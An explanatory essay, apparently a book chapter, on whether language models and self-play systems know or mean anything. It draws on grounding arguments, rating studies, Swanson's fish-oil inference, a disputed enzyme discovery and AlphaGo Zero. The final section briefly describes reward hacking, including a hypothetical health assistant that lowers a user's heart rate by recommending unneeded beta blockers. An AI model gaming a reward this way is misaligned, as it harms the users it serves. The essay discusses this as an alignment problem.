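Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose that you try to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, without knowing a word of the language. Every definition leads to more characters that you can't read. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing about the shape of a symbol determines what it means.
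2. Defining a symbol by other symbols helps only someone who already understands some of those.
3. So at least some symbols must get their meaning in another way, such as through an ability to recognise and handle the things they stand for.
4. A system that has only text has no such ability.
5. So its symbols mean something to the people who read them, but nothing to the system.

The third step doesn't require a learner to encounter what every word refers to. In Harnad's example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". Mary's education and much of a blind person's knowledge of animals work this way. The argument concerns a learner who starts without being able to recognise anything that words refer to. Harnad applied it to chatbots in *Language writ large*, which holds that they completely lack sensorimotor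 grounding. It attributes some of the apparent depth of their answers to constraints in human language that become visible only at very large scale.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on either island, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's reply to nearly anything A sends. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. A doesn't notice the change while they make small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how well B's turned out. Later, a bear attacks A, who urgently asks how to fight it off with two sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

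Bender and Koller's general argument has three premises. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker uses it to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. A model's training text contains only the expressions. And no learner can infer a relation between two things from data about only one of them. If all three are true, a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

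The third premise is the weakest. Data about one thing can contain information about another if the first depends on the second. For example, someone who studied a harbour master's list of sailing times for long enough could discover a monthly cycle, even with no mention of the moon in the list, because ships wait for the tide and the tide follows the moon. What people write depends on the world in many similar ways. The premise is still partly true, because the reader of the list would not learn that anything in the sky caused the cycle. Similarly, someone might learn from text that "yellow" is to "blue" roughly as "white" is to "black", without learning what any of the four words stands for.

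The story has also turned out to be a poor prediction. Chatbots now give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks, because many people have written about surviving bear attacks. Bender and Koller could reply that their octopus had heard too little conversation to produce the advice, and that it would understand no more if it had heard enough. But then we could no longer use the argument to predict what a text-only system will get wrong.

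### How words might reach the world anyway

One reply is that the octopus's words refer to things the way most people's do. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers that leads back to whoever first gave the name. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist still refers to him when using his name. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, as Millière and Buckner describe, extend this to language models. If a model counts as part of a community whose words have this kind of history, its words can refer too, however little it knows about what they refer to.

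Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name as others had used it, and it is doubtful that a model intends anything. Steffen Koch suggests that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because it makes the model continue past usage. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and allows mechanical repetition to pass reference on. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to cultural technologies such as libraries, whose contents are meaningful because people wrote them. They acknowledge that invented names are a difficulty for their view, since a chatbot can draw a picture out of typed characters and make up a name for part of it, and it can't have inherited that name from anyone.

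This reply works better for reference than for knowledge. The words in a photocopied letter refer to the people the letter is about, but the photocopier knows nothing about them. Inherited reference would allow a model's sentences to be true or false of the world, which removes at most one obstacle to the model having knowledge.

Dimitri Mollo and Raphaël Millière look inside the model for the connection between words and the world. They call their version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem the vector grounding problem, because a language model works with vectors, or lists of numbers, rather than symbols. In their view, an internal state is about rain if it carries information about rain and has the function of doing so. The model gets this information from its corpus, since people tend to write "it's raining" when it rains. The function comes from training, and their argument for this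 relies largely on posttraining, where human raters can reward accuracy.

How well feedback from raters grounds a model depends on what the raters reward. If they can't check the answers and choose whichever sounds best, training favours internal states that track what sounds good to them. On Mollo and Millière's account, a model could therefore be well grounded on questions its raters could check and poorly grounded on the rest.

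Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question whether meaning needs reference. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, even though no such machine exists. They hold that a word's meaning comes from its role among other words, such as what follows from it and what it rules out. Text is full of evidence about those roles. But Ned Block's original version of this theory also included links from the senses and to action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether patterns in which words come after others amount to patterns in which claims imply others.

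*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests leaving these theories open for now and asking whether systems with and without grounding differ in measurable ways.

### Testing models against people

In an early test, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared a standard chart of how similar colours look to people with the representations of colour words in language models trained only on text. The two arrangements matched to a significant degree, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. Although the models were small by present standards, they had learned from text some of the pattern that Jackson's lecturer could have described to Mary.

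Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used about 4,442 English words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 features. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, don't concern any particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling. The other five concern actions with parts of the body such as the hands or legs. The researchers gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Because the models at first kept answering that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, the researchers had to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing.

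They then checked whether a model's ratings agreed with an individual person's about as well as two people's agree with each other. The models met this standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general features, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. Correlations decline in the same way (1 would mean that a model ranked the words exactly as people do, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated). On pleasantness, GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 and GPT-4 reached 0.93. On actions of the foot and leg, the correlations were only 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4 in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study.

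The question behind these scores was about what human beings experience, and Mary could have answered it from her books. So a low score means that the model lacked facts that text could in principle have given it. The scores don't measure whether a model has experiences. Xu and colleagues suggest that results on movement may have been especially poor because people seldom write down what their legs do, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body.

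A later experiment favours the first explanation. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extra training on human ratings. They then measured how closely the model matched people in which words it treated as similar in their sensory and motor features. On English words, the match rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577 on the English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match on movement also improved, from 0.105 to 0.345. Because the model gained no senses or body during training, much of the gap seems to come from information that people rarely write down but that ratings can supply.

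This result may overstate what the model learned about smells and movements. When Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers about the same kind of material, its ratings improved very little, so it may have learned partly how to fill in a rating scale.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". They asked each model to list whatever came to mind, as psychologists had asked people to do, and sorted the answers into categories such as sensation, emotion and word association. The correlation between one group of people and another was about 0.97, but no model's correlation with people was above 0.37. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less often. They also resembled one another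 more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. A second experiment with different words and categories gave nearly the same result, with a correlation of at most 0.33 between models and people, compared with 0.91 among people. The gap is therefore unlikely to be explained by the first experiment's use of English translations of the original German words.

The models did far better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, colour and 12 other dimensions. The best model then reached about 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The contrast resembles Connolly's experiment with fruit, in which blind people could say that a banana is yellow but didn't sort by colour. In both cases the facts are available on request but play a smaller part in unprompted thought, or whatever corresponds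 to it in a model. This may describe what is missing without perception better than a list of unknown facts would.

### What images add

Most leading models now learn from images as well as text, so few are still in the octopus's position. An image gives a model a connection to the world that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words. A photograph of a flower records its shape and colour whether or not the photographer noticed them.

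Xu and colleagues studied the effect of training on images by comparing GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on them, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had not. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the word features most closely tied to vision. For example, its ratings of how easy a word is to picture had a correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings, compared with 0.26 for GPT-3.5. Across all 18 features, how closely a feature was tied to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

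This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of which OpenAI has not disclosed. Other results in the same research are evidence against images being the whole explanation. Gemini had trained on images and still fell short of the human standard on all six senses, including vision. DeepSeek-V3, which handles only text, did about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, yet before Wu and colleagues gave it extra training, vision was its worst feature, with a correlation of −0.08. The three models from 2026 that did poorly at listing what came to mind for abstract words also accept images.

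Images give a model something Mary's books couldn't give her. A model that can pick out red tomatoes in a photograph has an ability to recognise red, which is one of the abilities Lewis thought she gained on her release. If the ability reply is right, such a model has part of what it takes to know what red looks like and might acquire the rest, but if Conee is right, it has none of it unless it also has experiences. The studies of ratings can't settle this, because someone who had never seen red could learn to give the same ratings.

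### Whether training on a corpus is being told

Most human knowledge that comes from words is testimony, and a language model's knowledge might seem to be testimony too. When a history teacher tells a pupil that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648, for example, the pupil understands the sentence, recognises that the teacher is telling her something, and believes it because she trusts the teacher. If the teacher knows the date, the pupil now knows it too. If the date turns out to be wrong, she can blame the teacher.

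Pretraining has almost none of these features. Nobody addresses the model, and the corpus contains the teacher's sentence alongside novels, jokes, propaganda and examination answers with the wrong date. Training adjusts the model to predict all of them, so it has to learn what members of a flat-earth forum would write as well as what an astronomer would write. A pupil who heard both would have to believe one or suspend judgement.

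The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose that 70% of the passages containing a certain question answer it with A and 30% with B, and that nothing else in the passages tells them apart. If the model gives A the probability p and B the probability 1 − p, its average loss is −[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)], which is lowest when p = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.7, the share of passages that answer A. A pupil who is 70% sure of A is instead estimating how likely A is to be true, and that estimate should be far below 70% if A is a popular myth.

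Learning from many sources can still be an advantage. If 1,000 writers each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they err independently, the chance that most of them are wrong is below one in a billion, which is lower than any single teacher's chance of error. But writers copy from one another, and if all 1,000 took the answer from the same encyclopedia, the majority's answer is no more reliable than the encyclopedia's.

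A model is more like a historian working through an archive than like the pupil. The historian treats the letters as evidence rather than simply believing them. She notices which writers contradict one another and which had reason to lie, and draws conclusions that none of them stated. A model may learn to do some of this, because knowing who is likely to be well informed helps it predict what they will write. But the historian knows what a letter is, and she began with a great deal of knowledge that didn't come from letters.

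Posttraining is more like a classroom because, as Xu and colleagues note, the people who judge the model's answers can bring in knowledge that they didn't get from text. Someone who ranks an accurate description of a smell above an inaccurate one is passing on a little of what they learned by smelling. But a ranking doesn't include the reason one answer was better, and the model can't request it.

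The closest thing to ordinary testimony happens after training, such as when a user tells a chatbot that a meeting has moved to Thursday and the chatbot plans accordingly. The user is addressing the chatbot and means it to rely on what they say. The conversation doesn't change the chatbot's parameters, so the chatbot loses the information when the conversation ends unless it has a separate memory.

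## What a large corpus holds that no reader knows

Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would finish about three billion words in seventy years. A corpus of ten trillion words would take more than three thousand such lifetimes to read. So what people have written may well imply conclusions that nobody has drawn, because nobody has read all the relevant pages. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge".

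### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which the small blood vessels in their fingers and toes narrow sharply, usually in the cold. Doctors who studied it had reported that patients' blood was often thicker than normal and that their platelets, which start blood clots, stuck together too readily. Other researchers had found that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky, and helps vessels relax. Swanson read both sets of articles and put them together:

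1. Thick blood, sticky platelets and narrowed vessels go with Raynaud's syndrome.
2. Fish oil reduces all three.
3. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

Nobody had proposed this before, although both premises had been published. The two groups of researchers worked on different subjects and had little reason to read each other's work.

A trial soon followed, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (Digiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989). It randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or an olive oil placebo. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) quotes the researchers' early conclusion that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and may delay the narrowing of their blood vessels. The trial was small, and the benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's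 was not caused by another disease.

Before the trial, what the two literatures contained was "knowledge" only in a loose sense. The conclusion doesn't follow strictly from the premises, since fish oil might have thinned the blood too little to matter. Nobody believed the conclusion either, so on the traditional analysis nobody knew it. Swanson took his use of the word from Karl Popper, who counted the contents of books and journals as objective knowledge even if nobody had read them. Someone who thinks knowledge requires a knower can say instead that the journals contained the materials for knowledge, and that Swanson was the first to use them.

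Swanson didn't need a machine to draw the inference, and any doctor could follow it, so his case doesn't support the strong claim that machines know things people could not know. It does show why a machine might be useful, since 10,000 medical topics form almost 50 million pairs and a researcher can't tell in advance which pairs are worth reading about together.

### Joining facts from separate documents

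A language model trains on text about both fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, and both topics change the same parameters, but that doesn't guarantee that the model connects them. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether models can infer something that no single training document states. In one task, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extra training on the distances between familiar cities and a mystery city, which the documents identified only by a number. A single distance narrows the city's location to a circle, so no one document was enough to identify it. Afterwards, the models could often name the city, such as Paris, and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning.

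In another of the five tasks, the researchers trained models on individual input-output pairs from a mathematical function, and the models could then write down the function. This sometimes worked even when the models couldn't find the pattern from examples in the prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially when the pattern was complicated.

Swanson's two premises form a chain, in which the end of one is the beginning of the next, whereas the distances are all evidence about a single city. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, trained models on invented facts that form such chains, for example who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. When the two facts appeared in different documents, a model asked where the person's spouse was born did no better than chance if it had to answer at once, but succeeded if it could write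 out the intermediate step. A later version of the study found that models could answer at once if one of the two facts was a real one from pretraining, so the failure may be partly because models learn invented facts less thoroughly.

These results suggest that training alone often fails to connect two related facts, and that the model connects them when a question leads it to recall both. Models now commonly write out long reasoning before they answer, which removes much of the difficulty of connecting the facts. But someone who asks whether fish oil might help with Raynaud's syndrome has already done the hardest part of Swanson's work by choosing the pair. A fairer test would be to ask a model for promising treatments that nobody has suggested, and then see how many prove effective in a trial.

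### Averaging away individual mistakes

A corpus can also support better answers than any of its writers could give, even if no fact in it is new. Suppose that five judges answer yes-or-no questions, that each is right 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, and the probability of that is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84.

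So the majority is right about 84% of the time, though no judge does better than 70%.

A model trained on the judges' answers can take this vote without anyone designing it to. Pretraining pushes the probability it gives each answer towards the share of judges who give that answer. If three judges answer A and two answer B, the model learns to give A a probability of about 0.6. Sampling from these probabilities amounts to picking a judge at random, which gives 70% accuracy. Engineers can make the majority's answer more likely by lowering a setting called the temperature, T. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With T at 0.25, the 0.6 becomes about 0.84, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the majority's answer approaches 1.

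In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this effect in chess. They trained models on transcripts of online games between players below a maximum rating, then had the models play at low temperature. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform its players in this way, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its training games. They also proved that a model that perfectly imitates a mixture of players can't beat the best of them unless something like a lower temperature favours its likelier moves.

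An imitator can be better than the players it imitates if they make different mistakes and tend to agree on the good moves. The study mattered because many people had assumed this was impossible. Nobody needed its method to get good chess, since chess programs had been far stronger than any person for years.

It holds up better when people share their mistakes. Suppose that each judge gets 90% of the straightforward questions right, and these make up three quarters of the total. The rest involve a popular misconception, and each judge gets only 10% of them right. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. The majority of five is right on more than 99% of the straightforward questions but on fewer than 1% of the others, or about 75% altogether. A million judges would do no better, because the majority would still share the misconception.

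A model could avoid this problem if it learned which sources to trust. In a sequel, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues distinguished between averaging out mistakes, selecting the right expert for each question, and combining skills that no single expert had all of. There is some evidence that models can learn to select reliable sources. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, after training on examples that agreed with the reliable sources and contradicted the others. But a model has no such examples to learn from when nearly every source repeats the same misconception and nothing else in the corpus conflicts with it.

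### Finding a result that specialists had missed

Sometimes one document already contains all the knowledge that people want, but they don't know it exists. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found papers in which other mathematicians had already solved them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that tracks the more than a thousand problems Erdős left behind, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and Weil deleted his post.

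Finding a proof is different from inventing one, as the critics said, but the searches found something that Bloom, who follows these problems more closely than almost anyone, hadn't known. A paper can settle an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős, or state the result in the vocabulary of another field. Its author knows the theorem and Bloom knows the problem, but possibly nobody knows that the theorem solves the problem. In that case, a successful search joins two pieces of knowledge, much as Swanson did.

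Models have since gone well beyond searching. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Erdős problems left open for decades are now being solved at a rate of several a month. The 2025 dispute is therefore poor evidence about what models can do today, but the difficulty it exposed remains. When a model produces a proof without naming a source, mathematicians can check whether the proof is correct much more easily than whether its main idea was already in the model's training corpus.

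### Libraries and librarians

Joining, averaging and retrieval all start from what people wrote, so perhaps the knowledge belongs to those people and the model only passes it on. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue for a view of this kind in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*. They compare models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that other people have gathered. On this view, it is a mistake to think of a model as an intelligent agent.

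Alison Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy had earlier argued that passing on what others have found is a different ability from finding things out. They asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, offering them objects that included a ruler and a round-bottomed teapot. Most writing about geometry associates rulers with compasses, but the teapot's base could be traced. The models of 2023 chose the useful object less often than people did. The experiment separates what a corpus associates with an object from what someone could do with it, though the scores are weak evidence about models three years later.

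The obvious objection is that a library doesn't draw conclusions. A medical library in 1985 contained both halves of the argument about fish oil, but nobody connected them until Swanson read them. A model that connected them would seem to be drawing the conclusion, as Swanson did, as well as storing the material, as the library did.

Defenders of the view have a good answer in the case of markets. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. The price combines information from thousands of buyers and sellers, none of whom has all of it, yet nobody concludes that the market is a thinker. Averaging in a language model is similar. The comparison fits joining less well, because a price comes without premises, whereas a model can produce the two facts about fish oil and an explanation of how they support the conclusion.

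Lederman and Mahowald asked whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. They defend the library view against the simplest form of the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before, since a new sentence can get its meaning from the human-written text behind it. The names that chatbots invent remain a problem for them. Crediting the model with beliefs and intentions would solve it, and they point out that interpretationists, who attribute beliefs wherever beliefs best explain behaviour, could do so without supposing that the model is conscious or even intelligent.

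Their defence concerns meaning and leaves the question about knowledge open. "Fish oil may help people with Raynaud's syndrome" contains only existing words, so if a model wrote it, each word would have its usual meaning. That doesn't show that any of the people who used those words before believed the sentence or had grounds for it. If a model had been the first to write it, with the right premises, we would have to say either that the model knew it first or that nobody knew it until someone read the output.

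### A disputed enzyme discovery

A case from September 2026 raised the same choice and added a dispute about who had made a discovery first. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's Claude model had made a biological discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial system, recognisable by its repeated DNA sequences, that biologists adapted into a gene-editing tool.

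In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude survey 1.9 billion protein clusters for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, some 950 copies of Claude worked in parallel for about 21 hours. They identified more than 200,000 of the enzymes, examined about 3,500 more closely and shortlisted 20. One copy found a long row of repeated DNA units beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, compared the arrangement with known systems, searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce separate pieces of RNA during infection.

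Unlike Swanson's articles, a DNA database consists mostly of sequences that machines have read from samples and that no person has looked at closely. Anyone could have seen the array of repeats, but nobody had stated even the premises. This stretches the idea of undiscovered public knowledge from written claims to recorded data.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already made essentially the same finding. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* dates his group's discovery to 2022. The group called the systems "jumbotrons" and had not published them. But Mestre had used Claude extensively in his research and shared drafts of his thesis with it. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he told CNN he could not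 show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thinks his material may have reached the model through training, but he thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the announcement implied. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether Claude noticed the repeats without drawing on Mestre's work. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude's session transcripts show it reading the DNA directly and recognising the repeats, and they trace this to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. If those signals respond to repeats in general, the model could have noticed these without having been trained on Mestre's work. Anthropic also describes the system's function as unknown, whereas Mestre says that the enzymes are retrons, which make DNA from an RNA template. We might expect a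 model that had learned from his thesis to mention that. But all the internal evidence comes from Anthropic, and a transcript can't rule out that earlier training made one pattern among thousands seem more worth reporting.

Mestre prefers an explanation based on the people involved. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that the study's lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The scientists chose the enzyme family, the database and the request for "interesting new examples". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still saw a real change in how much the model had to judge for itself what was interesting. Both views can be right, since a doctoral student whose supervisor suggests a promising family of enzymes still makes the discovery if she notices the repeats.

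Whether the finding was new depends on whose knowledge it is compared with. Takagi (2023), in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research*, argues that things are always new or unknown to someone in particular, and that a machine copying human research methods might discover only what is unknown to itself. If Mestre is right, the finding was new to readers of the published literature but not to his own group. Claude's literature search couldn't have revealed this, because it could find only public material. Bloom's list has the same limitation, since a problem stays listed as open until someone tells him it has been solved.

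The source of the sentence also depends on which history is true. If the model took the idea from Mestre's drafts, the knowledge was his group's and reached Anthropic without a citation. If it didn't, two groups found the same thing independently, as often happens in science, with one of them using a model. The laboratory results support the finding equally well in either case. Anthropic can check whether the drafts were in its training data, but outsiders can't, because the company doesn't publish its corpus.

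## Knowledge gained without human teaching: self-play, instruments and copying

A language model learns from its corpus, which consists of things that people wrote or recorded. Some machines acquire abilities with much less human help. A program can become stronger at Go than any person without studying any human games. A network can infer something from a photograph that no doctor taught it to look for. A copy of a network can immediately do whatever the original took months to learn.

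### Learning Go from the rules

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human experts' moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and trained on no human games, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

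AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for every move and a number v, its estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The parameters are random at the start, so these outputs are worthless. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short simulations of how the game might continue. The network suggests which moves to explore and evaluates the positions they lead to.
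2. The program plays a move that the search explored often, and continues in this way for both sides until the game ends.
3. A fixed scoring rule determines the winner. The result z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the proportions in which the search explored the moves, and v comes closer to z.

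At each step of a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far. U is a bonus for moves that look promising or that the search has neglected:

U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move),

where P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. Suppose the search has made 100 visits in total. A move with P = 0.4 and 9 visits gets a bonus of 0.4c, while an untried move with P = 0.05 gets 0.5c. The search therefore tries unlikely moves now and then, but returns often only to those that turn out well.

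In the fourth step, the training algorithm reduces the loss (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here p is the network's probability for each move and π is the search's. If the network gave a move 10% but the search spent 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it, training raises that probability towards 50%. If v was 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises v. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. The cycle can start from random play because even random games end, and the rules determine who won.

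AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one defeated it within its first day of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a program that used the same learning method but had started from human games.

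After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. It later found corner sequences that professionals had worked out over centuries, and then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Top players now study those variations, according to an interview with David Silver quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). But the program learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things a human pupil learns.

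In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), training a separate network for each. The chess network played 44 million games in nine hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. Given only the rules, it also found and often played the twelve openings most popular among people.

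DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2021) interprets this as freedom from human ways of forming abstractions, and argues that the "thought" of such systems may be dramatically alien to ours. Some of the moves these programs found, such as AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee, shocked experts. But AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, also arrived at many of the moves that people teach. Independence from human games evidently doesn't guarantee different content, since the game itself pushes any strong player towards some of the same moves. This overlap doesn't settle whether the network represents those moves as people do.

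### What the designers still supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero received. It had the complete rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. Its scoring rule differed from the ones people use, because those aren't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. Its input was a 19-by-19 grid, like the board. The designers also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference, so each position could serve as eight training examples.

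AlphaZero started with even less built-in knowledge. Silver and colleagues stopped using board symmetries, which don't hold in chess because pawns move only forwards, and kept nearly all other settings the same across chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could master all three. But the designers still encoded how the pieces move and chose the search method, the kind of network and the goal of winning.

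The most important thing AlphaZero's developers supplied was a perfect description of the world in which the program acts. It never has to find out how a knight moves, and it can't be wrong about whether a position is checkmate. Everything it learns about chess follows from rules it already has. In that respect its knowledge resembles mathematics, but the program estimates from a great many games which moves tend to win, instead of deducing this step by step. A mathematician might similarly come to believe a conjecture after checking millions of cases.

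Two children with a chessboard and a rule booklet could also learn without a teacher, though they would learn far less. Someone who played ten games a day for seventy years would finish about 255,000 games, so AlphaZero's 44 million would take more than 170 lifetimes. Self-play is an extreme form of practice, a familiar source of knowledge, in a setting where practice always yields a clear result.

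### Experience outside games

David Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, think that machines should learn about the real world in much the same way. Their argument, which Silver and Sutton (2025) make in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Imitating people can make a system competent, but in many fields it probably can't make it better than people, and the supply of useful human data is running out.
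2. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs aren't in that data.
3. Progress therefore needs data that keeps improving as the system does.
4. A system that acts and observes the consequences generates such data for itself.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

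Silver and Sutton go further than the first premise when they write that systems trained on human data and judgements "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The chess models that outplayed everyone in their training data are a counterexample, as is any model that is the first to connect two published facts. The argument is much stronger when applied to mistakes that nearly everyone shares. Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events as the actions of spirits. Averaging what people said would not have corrected this, but experiments could have.

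They propose replacing "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an answer before anyone has tried it, with "grounded" rewards that measure what happens. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who bakes the cake and tastes it, rather than from an expert who reads the recipe and guesses whether the cake will be good. For larger goals, they suggest signals such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels in the air.

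Few goals, however, come with a signal as good as winning at chess. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier self-taught systems didn't move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. *Echo* (2026) describes the problem for an AI agent working in a setting such as a digital office. The agent can observe what changed after it acted, but it gets no automatic signal of whether the user wanted that change. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that an open-ended task can have many good answers, each satisfying only parts of the request.

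A partial signal can also teach the wrong thing. A health assistant rewarded for lowering its user's resting heart rate could do so by recommending beta blockers to someone who doesn't need them. Dharna and colleagues collect real cases in which systems earned a reward while defeating its purpose. As a remedy, Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust the reward over time. That would catch many errors, but only those that users notice, so it brings back some of the dependence on human judgement that Silver and Sutton wanted to escape. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that powerful AI may learn mainly by trial and error, but argues that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably care about what people want.

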